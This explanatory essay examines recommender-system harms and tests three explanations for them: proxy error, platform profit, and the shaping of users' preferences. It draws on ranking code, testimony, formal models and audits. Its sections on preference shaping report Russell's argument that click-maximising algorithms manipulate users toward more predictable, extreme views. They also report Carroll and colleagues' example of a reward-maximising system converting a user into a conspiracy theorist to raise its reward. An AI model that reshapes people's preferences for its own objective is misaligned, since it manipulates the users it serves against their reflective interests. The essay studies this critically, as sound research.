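# Telling apart proxy error, interest conflict and preference shaping in recommender harms

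## How an engagement-ranked feed works and three diagnoses of its harms

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders what a person sees on a service such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X. "Platform" here means the company that runs the service, and "engagement" means the behaviour the company records there, such as clicks, likes, comments, visits and time spent. Most widely used recommenders predict engagement with each item and put the highest-scoring items first.

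Many people regret the time they spend on these feeds. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites earlier studies in which people persuaded to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. There are three competing explanations: the recommender may measure the wrong thing, the platform may profit from what hurts the user, or the recommender may change what the user wants. It matters which is right because a better measure will not help much if the platform doesn't want to use it.

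### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023 and released a major update in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed one post through the 2025 version. The post is a reply by someone with a paid blue checkmark, and the system considers showing it to a viewer who does not follow the writer.

When the viewer opens the For You timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. Others, like the reply, come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, through a component that merges about 35 sources. Fixed rules then remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, and posts the viewer has already seen. Other services add information to the remaining posts, such as whether the writer is verified and a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests.

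Next, a machine-learning model estimates 15 probabilities for each post, one for each kind of response the viewer might make: a like, a reply, a repost and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p is the predicted probability of a response and w is the weight X gives that response. The code then reduces the example post's score twice, once because the viewer does not follow the writer and once because the post is a reply. By default it multiplies the score by 0.75 each time, which leaves 0.5625 of the original, though X can override those defaults. Further filters, if X has turned them on, remove posts that Grok, the company's language model, has flagged as spam, gore, violence or adult content. The feed then shows the highest-scoring posts, with advertisements and other modules between them.

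The probabilities are forecasts, while the weights, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, are a judgement about what each response is worth. In X's 2023 weights, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. The 2025 code omitted the working values, and every weight in it defaulted to zero. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and that copying a post's link now counts forty times as much as a like. The weight on a reply fell to 5.0, according to Li and Gao.

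A change of that size can reorder a feed. In an invented example, a viewer has a 2% chance of replying to an angry clip, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it. For a photograph of a friend's garden, the chances are 0.5%, 2% and 30%. Under the 2023 weights, the clip scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33 and the photograph about 0.24, so the clip ranks first. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and nothing else changes, the clip scores 0.16 and the photograph 0.195, so the photograph ranks first.

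Other platforms use the same kind of sum. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds up weighted predictions for likes, comments, plays and playing time. They also report that when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a thumbs-up, and internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry face to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Li and Gao treat replies as better evidence of quality than likes because replying is slower and takes more effort. This is reasonable on average, but a weighted sum doesn't account for why people respond, so it counts insulting replies too.

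Some signals push a post down. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that Twitter's earlier release gave a high weight to a predicted "not interested" response, which gives users some means of correcting their feeds. The institute added that platforms adjust their weights often, so any published list soon goes out of date. The general design has lasted longer. The feed X described in 2026 ranks posts with a new model adapted from Grok, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

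### How experiments decide which ranking survives

Milli and colleagues report that employees mostly choose the weights by hand, drawing on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B test results. In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to either the current ranking or a changed version, then compares the two groups' averages after some days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the change. X's code suits such tests because the company supplies the weights as settings while the system runs, and these can differ between the two groups.

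Suppose engineers test a new set of weights and the test group spends 0.5% more time in the app. If time spent is the measure of success, the platform gives the new version to everyone, and it becomes the baseline for the next test. Fifty such gains, if they compound, add up to about 28% more time, even if nobody intended an increase that large. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, described a similar process to a United States Senate subcommittee in October 2021. In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she describes a growth division that makes tiny tweaks "constantly, constantly, constantly."

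A/B tests are very good at measuring how a change affects a chosen metric. The problem is the platform's choice of metric. A version that left people more satisfied but shortened their visits would lose a test on time spent. The platform could use survey answers instead, but it has far more data on behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite Netflix, which came to rely more on what people watch than on the ratings they give, because ratings are scarcer.

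### How attention becomes revenue

Most large feeds cost the user nothing, and advertisers pay for space in them. A rough account of what one user brings in is:

revenue = items seen × ad load × average price per advertisement

Ad load is the share of what a user sees that is advertising. Someone who scrolls past 300 items at an ad load of 10% sees 30 ads. At a hypothetical price of one cent per ad, the platform earns 30 cents, or 60 cents if the person stays twice as long and scrolls at the same pace. At the 2021 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar put Facebook's advertising revenue at $51.58 per user in the United States and Canada for the previous quarter. Haugen said that when computers pick the content, people spend more time on the platform and the company makes more money.

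The formula leaves out whether the user comes back. A person who closes the account in disgust sees no more advertisements, so a platform that plans far enough ahead has a commercial reason to care about users' regret. How strong that reason is depends on how many people quit and how soon.

### What people do, what they say and what they value

A user opens a video feed at nine in the evening, meaning to stay for ten minutes. The feed shows a stranger shouting at a shop assistant, then a politician's insult, then other people's reactions to the insult. The user watches most of the clips to the end, leaves two angry comments, sends one clip to a friend, and puts the phone down at eleven, regretting how they spent the evening. The platform now has a record of two hours of watching, many completed clips, two comments and a share, but no record of the user's regret.

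Revealed preferences are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and this user's behaviour suggests they want many outrage clips. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked, and if surveyed at eleven o'clock, the user would have said they wanted fewer.

User value is how worthwhile a person judges something on reflection, whether or not they clicked on it or watched it. Milli and colleagues define the value of an item in much the same way. They treat a like as better evidence of value than a click, because people also click on things they do not value. Survey answers may be better evidence still, but they can differ from user value because people forget, give the answer that sounds respectable, or answer in a passing mood. The user who complains at eleven might decide the next morning that the clip about the politician was worth seeing and the other hundred were not.

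### Three diagnoses

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. **Proxy error** is the diagnosis that harm arises because the proxy departs from user value, even if the platform means well. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate it with a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest ate without thinking and was hoping the bowl would go away. If the bowl had held salad, a refill might have been welcome. Their formal model divides a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and treats the forward-looking self's judgement as what the person really wants. In the outrage clips example, the impulsive self kept watching, the platform interpreted two hours of watching as approval, and tomorrow's feed will offer more of the same.

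It is easy to read too much into the paper's summary, which places the problem deeper than any platform's incentives. The paper assumes a platform that wants to make users happy and examines what goes wrong even then. A footnote defends this approach as essential even for readers who think profit is a large part of the trouble. The paper therefore shows that good intentions would not be enough, but it gives no evidence about what any actual company intends. It also doesn't argue against engagement as such, since more engagement does go with happier users for some kinds of content.

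**Interest conflict** is the diagnosis that harm arises because the platform gains from outcomes that are worse for users or society. The best-known testimony for it is *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), which says that Facebook repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and people's safety and "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits." On this view, the platform may already understand that the user regrets the evening. But two hours of clips carry more advertisements than ten minutes would, so a feed that let the user leave at ten past nine would earn less. Measuring regret more accurately would therefore not give the platform a reason to change the feed.

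Haugen's spoken answers were less simple than that sentence. When asked whether Facebook's remedy for its own harms was always more Facebook, she said she did not think the company had ever "set out to make a destructive platform." She also blamed its organisation. The growth teams worked apart from the teams that dealt with harm, and new growth projects regularly undid safety measures that the harm teams had fought for. She described a company in which "the metrics make the decision," which sounds much like proxy error, but added that letting them do so is itself a decision, for which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, is responsible. Interest conflict therefore requires that the company gain from the harm and that the gain help keep the harm going, but not that anyone wish users ill. She had worked on misinformation and counter-espionage. When Klobuchar asked whether teenagers were profitable,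 Haugen said she assumed so but had not worked on that directly.

**Preference shaping** is the diagnosis that harm arises because the recommender changes what users want, by design or as a side effect. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can do better than finding what the user already likes. The better solution, he writes, "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm gains by moving people towards the extremes. On this diagnosis, the user who watched the outrage clips had only a mild interest in them months earlier, but a steady supply turned that interest into an appetite, which led to the two hours of viewing.

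Russell's claim that feed algorithms learn to make people more predictable is much bolder than the other two diagnoses, and he attached large consequences to it, including the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He argues from what a reward-maximising system can be expected to do. The argument requires a system trained over a long horizon, so that it gains later from changing the user now. X's score, by contrast, adds up predicted responses to a single post and has no term for what the viewer will want next month. Such a score could still change tastes as a by-product, but nothing would be steering them towards predictability, which is the distinctive part of Russell's account. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he repeats that these algorithms learn to manipulate people into more predictable clicking, but writes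 only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. He also mixes this diagnosis with the other two. In *Human Compatible*, he mentions the revenue that predictable users generate, and a few pages later he sums up the whole episode as optimising the wrong objective.

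## Why the same harm fits all three diagnoses

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so collecting more observations of the same kind cannot favour one over the other. Explanations of recommender harms are often equivalent in this way. A feed full of outrage clips could come from a platform that misjudges what its users want, one that profits at their expense, or one that has changed their tastes.

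YouTube illustrated this difficulty in 2012, when it switched its recommender from favouring videos that people clicked on to favouring videos that kept them watching. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two accounts of the switch. The user-quality account is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that people liked what they found. The revenue account is that watch time turns into advertising more directly than clicks do. Both can be true, and YouTube gave both reasons in a blog post for creators, writing that viewers watching more "signals to us that they're happier" and also opens up more revenue for its partners.

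In a later post, YouTube reported that the switch immediately cut views by 20%, a loss it said it accepted to give viewers more value. This loss is weak evidence of the company's motives if its income depends mainly on watching time, as the revenue account holds, because the 2012 post reported that total watching time rose immediately.

### Three platforms that show the same clip

Three invented platforms each have to decide which of two videos to put at the top of the feed. One is a how-to video that holds a user for 5 minutes and is worth 4 to them on reflection. The other is an outrage clip that holds them for 9 minutes and is worth 1. Each minute of watching brings in 0.4 cents, so the how-to video earns 2.0 cents and the clip earns 3.6.

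The first platform aims to show people what they value, but it has no direct measure of value, so it uses minutes instead. It shows the clip because nine minutes is more than five.

Platform two aims to maximize revenue. It may know that users get more out of the how-to video, but it shows the clip because the clip earns 3.6 cents and the video earns only 2.0.

Platform three aims to show people what they value, and it measures their current judgement correctly. However, it launched without any ratings and showed everyone the clip for the first four months. By then users had acquired a taste for the clip, and they now rate it 5 and the how-to video 3. Platform three therefore shows the clip too.

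The three feeds would look the same to an outsider, and the viewing records would show the same nine minutes. An A/B test comparing the two videos on minutes or revenue would favour the clip on all three platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that such tests cannot easily show whether users are better off.

Even a platform that cares explicitly about harm can produce the same ranking as one that doesn't. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, several of them at Meta, model a recommender that never shows harmful items itself. Users can ignore its suggestions, though, and look for something on their own, and some fraction h of those searches ends in something harmful. If c is the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation, the chance of harm is (1 − c)h. A platform that wants clicks but gives harm a penalty of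 λ then tries to maximise

c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh

As long as users' tastes stay fixed, h is a constant, and the expression is largest when c is largest, whatever the size of the penalty. A platform that ignores harm (λ = 0) and one that penalizes it heavily therefore choose the same ranking, so nobody could infer λ from the feed. This no longer holds if what people watch changes their tastes, because today's recommendations can then change h. A harm penalty that treats tastes as fixed may then have no effect.

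Behaviour also underdetermines motive for a more general reason. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes their biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because an account that reverses all the person's goals can be about as simple as the sensible one.

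Their proof concerns people, but it also applies to companies. Platform one pursues a good goal badly, while platform two pursues a selfish goal competently. To tell them apart, an observer has to assume something about how companies act on their goals, for example that a company that wants to please its users will adopt a better measure once it has one. Every test of the three diagnoses needs such an assumption.

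### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose all three platforms receive a free and accurate measure of user value. Platform one, which had only minutes watched to go on, learns that the how-to video is worth 4 and the clip 1, and switches to the how-to video. Platform two keeps showing the clip because the clip still earns more. Platform three already had an accurate measure, and on that measure the clip still scores higher, 5 to 3.

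Now suppose instead that advertisers pay a fixed monthly sum for each user, so revenue no longer depends on minutes. Platform two loses its reason to prefer the clip over the how-to video. Both now earn the same, so its choice will depend on whatever else affects its income, such as whether people come back next month. Platform one keeps the clip because it still treats nine minutes as a sign of value, and platform three keeps it because its users still rate it higher.

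The remaining test compares each platform's users with similar people who have never seen its feed. On platforms one and two, both groups rate the clip 1 and the how-to video 4. On platform three, people who have never seen the feed give those same ratings, but its users rate the clip 5 and the how-to video 3. A survey of platform three's users alone would have shown only that they like the clip. The comparison is convincing only if the two groups were alike to begin with, which usually means that chance decided who saw the feed.

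A discriminating observation is a result that one diagnosis predicts and another does not. These three tests can supply such observations, and so can longer experiments, the platform's conduct and the record of services without advertising.

| Observation | Proxy error predicts | Interest conflict predicts | Preference shaping predicts | Where the prediction is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform gets a free, accurate measure of user value | It changes the ranking and regret falls | It keeps the ranking if a change would cost revenue | The ranking hardly moves, because the measure records the new tastes | A well-meaning firm may distrust the measure, and a profit-seeking one may adopt it to keep users |
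| Revenue stops depending on minutes | The ranking stays the same | The ranking changes | The ranking stays the same | Time spent may still help the firm in other ways |
| Users are compared with similar people who never saw the feed | Both groups have the same tastes | Both groups have the same tastes | Their tastes differ | People who avoid a service may have differed from the start |
| An experiment runs for many months | Costs to users appear that a short test missed, and the platform acts on them | The platform acts only on costs that reduce its revenue | Tastes drift during the test, and the drift outlasts it | Unhappy users may quit, which gives either kind of firm a reason to act |
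| The platform learns of a harm | It fixes the harm even at some cost | It delays, or fixes only what is cheap | No clear prediction about conduct, but a fix works slowly | The firm may doubt the evidence, or act only under public pressure |
| A similar service carries no advertising | The harm is just as common if the service ranks by engagement | The harm is less common | The harm is just as common if exposure is similar | A subscription service also wants to retain people |

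YouTube's surveys show why it is hard to infer a company's motives from its response to a better measure. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model then predicts how everyone else would have answered. A well-meaning company would do something like this, but so would a profit-seeking company that wanted to keep its users for years. A well-meaning company might also have good reasons not to rely on the measure, since few people answer surveys and the rest of the answers are predictions. Stronger evidence of an interest conflict would come from a company that accepts a measure as accurate, sees that a planned change lowers its score on that measure, and goes ahead anyway.

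Longer experiments have a similar weakness. YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. This looks like the correction of a misleading short-term signal, but a company that cared only about watch time would have made the same change. Separating proxy error from interest conflict requires a change that is good for users and bad for revenue, even in the long run.

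A lasting effect is also easy to mistake for a changed taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a large Chinese short-video platform that spent a week in 2022 promoting clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted clip, between one and five in the morning. Their use of the app during those hours rose by 14.75%, and eight weeks after the campaign it was still 3.6% above the control group's.

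Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. They believe it had shown some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it, and that the users' response to the reminders corrected the mistake. Recommendations then shifted towards games and anime and away from books and news. Users also played a larger share of the videos recommended to them in nearly every category. Better matching would explain that increase, but so would a change in the users, and the researchers did not ask users what they valued.

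Outsiders often cannot see what a company does after it learns of a harm, though this might be more revealing. When Fortune (2019) reported on YouTube's search for new measures of success, the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. That year, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It says this cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. It also says that many advertisers avoid such videos, so each view is a lost chance to earn money. If so, demoting them cost YouTube little, and a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

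The comparison with services that carry no advertising also needs care. A subscription service loses money when people cancel, so if heavy viewers cancel less often, it too gains from keeping people watching. Some platforms have other ways to make money from the time people spend on them. The one Luo and colleagues studied takes commissions on virtual gifts to live-streamers and on goods sold through its videos, and both depend on use. A publicly funded service would make a cleaner comparison, although a public broadcaster may also need large audiences to defend its budget.

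### Whether users simply wanted the content

The user-demand explanation is that the recommender shows people a lot of certain kinds of content because they want it. If so, there may be no harm for the three diagnoses to explain, at least from the user's point of view. The clip might still harm other people, for example by spreading a false accusation.

"Wanted" is ambiguous here, however. A user who watches the clip for nine minutes but would rate it 1 wanted it only on impulse. If the platform took the nine minutes as approval, that is proxy error. A user who rates it 5 after four months of exposure does want it, but perhaps only because of the exposure. User demand is an alternative to all three diagnoses only if people valued the clip highly before the recommender influenced them.

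Much of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers run automated accounts on a platform and record what it recommends. Several audits of YouTube found that accounts that blindly followed recommendations reached increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But studies of real people's browsing found that most viewers of extreme videos reached them in other ways, such as through subscriptions and links from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

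Their simulation has 600 users spread across the political spectrum and 600 items on five topics, ranging from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right items are worth a lot to a few users and little to everyone else. The recommender offers each user twenty items at a time, chosen from what similar users have consumed. In one run, users picked from these at random, as a simple audit bot would, and extreme items became more common whatever the starting point. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over twenty steps. When users instead followed their own preferences, they consumed no more extreme content than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

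An audit bot that follows every recommendation is a poor guide to what real people watch. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the effect depends on how niche the content is, so videos about Japanese carpentry could show the same pattern.

The simulation's users choose items in proportion to how much those items are worth to them, so none of them binges on something they regret. Their preferences also stay fixed. The simulation therefore excludes proxy error and preference shaping by assumption. This is fair for the paper's purpose, which was to show that a simple model could reconcile the two sets of findings, and the paper suggests shaped preferences as an extension. But these assumptions limit how much the result can count against those two diagnoses, and the simulation doesn't show that real users got what they valued.

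In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave bots the viewing histories of real people. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's record, so they started with identical histories. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had chosen, while the other three followed rules, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. The researchers did this for 125 people and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real person had, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers.

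This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pulling those viewers towards the extremes from one video to the next, at least after the company changed it in 2019. It is weaker evidence about where their tastes came from. The method compares what a person watched with what the recommender would have led them to watch, and attributes the difference to the person's own preference. It would do so even if years of earlier recommendations had helped form that preference.

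The newest audits use language models in place of simple bots. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts controlled by language models on X shortly after the American election of November 2024. Each account had one of 14 fixed personas based on census and survey data, and its language model chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. It also showed fewer left-leaning posts to right-leaning personas.

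Part of the objection to audits does not apply to these accounts, because they have preferences and act on them. Their findings also differ from those on YouTube, though the platforms, years and points of comparison differ too. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that valid conclusions depend on many choices of method, each with its own drawbacks. More basically, a fixed persona cannot acquire new tastes, so an audit that uses one cannot detect preference shaping. It also cannot distinguish proxy error from interest conflict, because one would expect a toxic feed from either.

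Another rival explanation is that creators are responsible. If people upload ten outrage clips for every how-to video, even a recommender with a perfect measure of value may have to show a lot of outrage. But what creators upload depends partly on what the recommender rewards. In its 2012 post, YouTube complained that rewarding clicks had encouraged "cleavage thumbnails". It also said that some creators were now shortening their videos to hold a larger share of viewers to the end, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. One way to separate the effect of supply from the effect of ranking is to rank the same catalogue differently. In the two-video example, the better video was already available, so a shortage of good material cannot explain why the platforms passed it over.

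### Judging harm when tastes have changed

With preference shaping, unlike the other two diagnoses, whether the platform is harming its users depends on which of their ratings count. On platforms one and two, users value the how-to video at 4 and the clip at 1 throughout, so they clearly lose 3 points of value when they are shown the clip instead of the video. On platform three, they also lose 3 points by the ratings they would have given at the start, but they gain 2 points by the ratings they give now.

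In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best by all the preferences a person might come to have. In their example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would now score being shown them at −100, but once converted he would score it at +100 each time. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him.

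Judging everything by Bob's original preferences avoids that result, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he arrives, the same rule would have the system keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either permitted influence that people would probably not want or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one where the system teaches Bob to enjoy poetry he once found tedious.

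One possible approach is to ask how a person's tastes would have developed otherwise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far someone's preferences under a given system differ from their preferences under a baseline, and limiting the size and speed of that shift. The right baseline depends on the setting, and might be minimal intervention for some services and a human tutor for an educational one. On platform three, the natural baseline is people who never saw the feed. Compared with that baseline, the value users place on the clip has moved by 4 points.

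That number shows how far tastes have moved, but someone still has to decide whether the move was bad. It might help to tell users how they acquired the taste and then ask whether they are glad to have it. Measuring the shift is also difficult because nobody can observe preferences directly. For this reason, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested its method only in simulation, where the researchers could know each user's true preferences.

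### Why mixed causes are normal

The three diagnoses are compatible, and all three probably apply to real platforms. A company can misread its users and profit from the mistake while its users slowly get used to what it shows them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) combines two of these causes. In Lerman's account, recommenders learn mainly from people's fast, emotional reactions, and what they then show people shapes the behaviour they learn from next. Lerman adds that small effects on individuals can build up into large effects on society. Profit is not one of Lerman's mechanisms, but it could easily work alongside them. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in other industries the pursuit of profit interacts with customers' psychology in complicated ways.

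Mixed causes make single tests harder to interpret. Suppose a fourth platform cares about both revenue and user value, and counts one cent of revenue as 2 points of value. It estimates value from minutes, at one point per minute. The clip scores 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 and the how-to video scores 5 + 4 = 9, so the platform shows the clip.

An accurate measure of value lowers the clip's score to 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 and the how-to video's to 4 + 4 = 8, so the clip still wins. If revenue stops depending on minutes but the platform keeps its old measure, the clip wins by 9 to 5. The how-to video wins, by 4 to 1, only when both changes happen together. A researcher who tried either change alone would see no effect on the ranking and might wrongly conclude that the cause played no part. Nor does it make sense here to ask what percentage of the harm each cause produces, because the harm ends only when both are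 removed.

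## Proxy error: behaviour that misreports what people value

A platform with no reason to harm its users can still serve them badly if it misreads their behaviour. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) find this fault in many algorithms trained on human behaviour. These algorithms predict something other than what their designers want. A recommender predicts clicks, but its designers hope to learn what people prefer. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnoses a radiologist makes in the moment, though its designers would rather have the radiologist's considered judgement.

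A formal model of this error, illustrated by a party host who keeps refilling the bowl of crisps, shows when longer sessions mean happier users and when they mean less happy ones.

### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who goes through a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities describe the situation:

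- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the outside option, meaning what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- **q** is the span of the content, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is its "moreishness", the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of those is worth v − W after subtracting what the user gave up. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no value and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives

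expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here is the value the user gets from the whole session, minus the value they could have got elsewhere. If the formula gives a negative number, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both session length and utility are zero.

Suppose v = 3 and W = 1. A feed with a span of 0.9 and no moreishness keeps the user for 10 items and gives them a utility of 20. The platform can lengthen the session in two ways.

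| Feed (v = 3, W = 1) | q | p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| Longer span | 18/19 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.9 | 20/21 | 30 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.9 | just over 20/21 | 0 | 0 |

Raising either p to 0.9 or q to 18/19 produces sessions of 19 items. The higher p cuts the user's utility almost in half, while the higher q nearly doubles it. An A/B test on session length would rate the two changes equally.

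More detailed records don't solve the problem. Session lengths vary more on the longer-span feed than on the moreish one, so a statistician who trusted the model could tell those two apart. But swapping the values of p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so no amount of data on session length could distinguish the two resulting feeds. For example, sessions average 14 items whether q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 or the reverse, but utility is 16 in the first case and 1 in the second.

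Asking users how satisfied they are at the end of each session could tell the two feeds apart. Kleinberg and colleagues derive how average utility changes with session length. On the feed worth 16, longer sessions are always better for the user. On the feed worth 1, utility peaks at about 3.7 for sessions of nine items and is negative at 22 items or more. A platform that saw satisfaction rise and then fall as sessions lengthened would have reason to suspect that its content was moreish.

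### Why users quit abruptly

The last two rows of the table show how a user can go "cold turkey". As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions grow from 10 items to 30, and every test along the way looks like a success until the user stops coming. The reflective self cannot shorten a session once the impulsive self is hooked, so it can only avoid long sessions by staying away altogether.

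Real users have different things they could be doing instead, so they would not all leave at the same point, and the platform would see longer sessions among fewer people. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of active users as well as the time each one spends. They also suggest looking at what happens when the app proposes a break. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, while people who were only hooked get a chance to leave.

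Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because gripping content is often better too. Suppose that v = 3 + p and q stays at 0.9. As p increases, utility rises from 20 to a peak of nearly 25 at a p of about 0.68, when sessions last about 12 items. Utility then falls as sessions keep lengthening, and reaches zero at nearly 40 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only up to the peak.

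Engagement can also mislead when nobody acts on impulse. A series of instructional videos may hold people longer than one short video that answers their question. With p = 0, a feed with v = 3 and q = 0.9 gives 10 items and a utility of 20, while a feed with v = 1.5 and q = 0.95 gives 20 items but a utility of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

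The model assumes that users know roughly how much good a visit will do them and that their tastes never change.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for a gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

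Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Readers also judged the ranking's political tweets to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. These tweets contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

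Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. So the ranking increased the time people spent while showing them political tweets they liked less, as proxy error predicts.

The overall result, however, is evidence against the claim that engagement is useless as a proxy. The error was concentrated in politics, and even there it was modest. But a chronological feed is a weak baseline, since it isn't designed to find what a person would value. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the audit can't show why Twitter kept the ranking.

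### Whether quicker choices mislead more

If people engage with things they don't value because they act without thinking, proxy error should grow as their choices become more automatic. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* using people's tendency to favour their own group, a bias many would disown.

In the main laboratory experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. The researchers attached names to the recommendations at random, so the race or gender a name suggested was unrelated to the film. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. The unhurried group chose films recommended by someone like themselves 1.4 percentage points more often than other films, and the rushed group did so 3.1 points more often.

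The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of new users. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the other algorithm. Nobody earned money from these rankings, and participants were randomly assigned to hurry or not, so neither interest conflict nor a difference in underlying tastes between rushed and unhurried participants plausibly explains the gap. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of proxy error than an audit of a commercial platform can be.

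A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Their own-group preference was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 points when they were not, neither distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm can reveal and amplify a bias too small to detect in individual choices, because it averages over many similar cases. That is possible, but algorithms also pick up chance patterns in small samples, and the men's actual choices did not show more bias when they were rushed.

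The team also audited Facebook. Over video calls, 662 American users rated how much they wanted to see the posts near the top of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from friends of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The team detected no such gap in Facebook's list of suggested friends, and people report thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The results were similar for 200 users in India, with religion in place of race.

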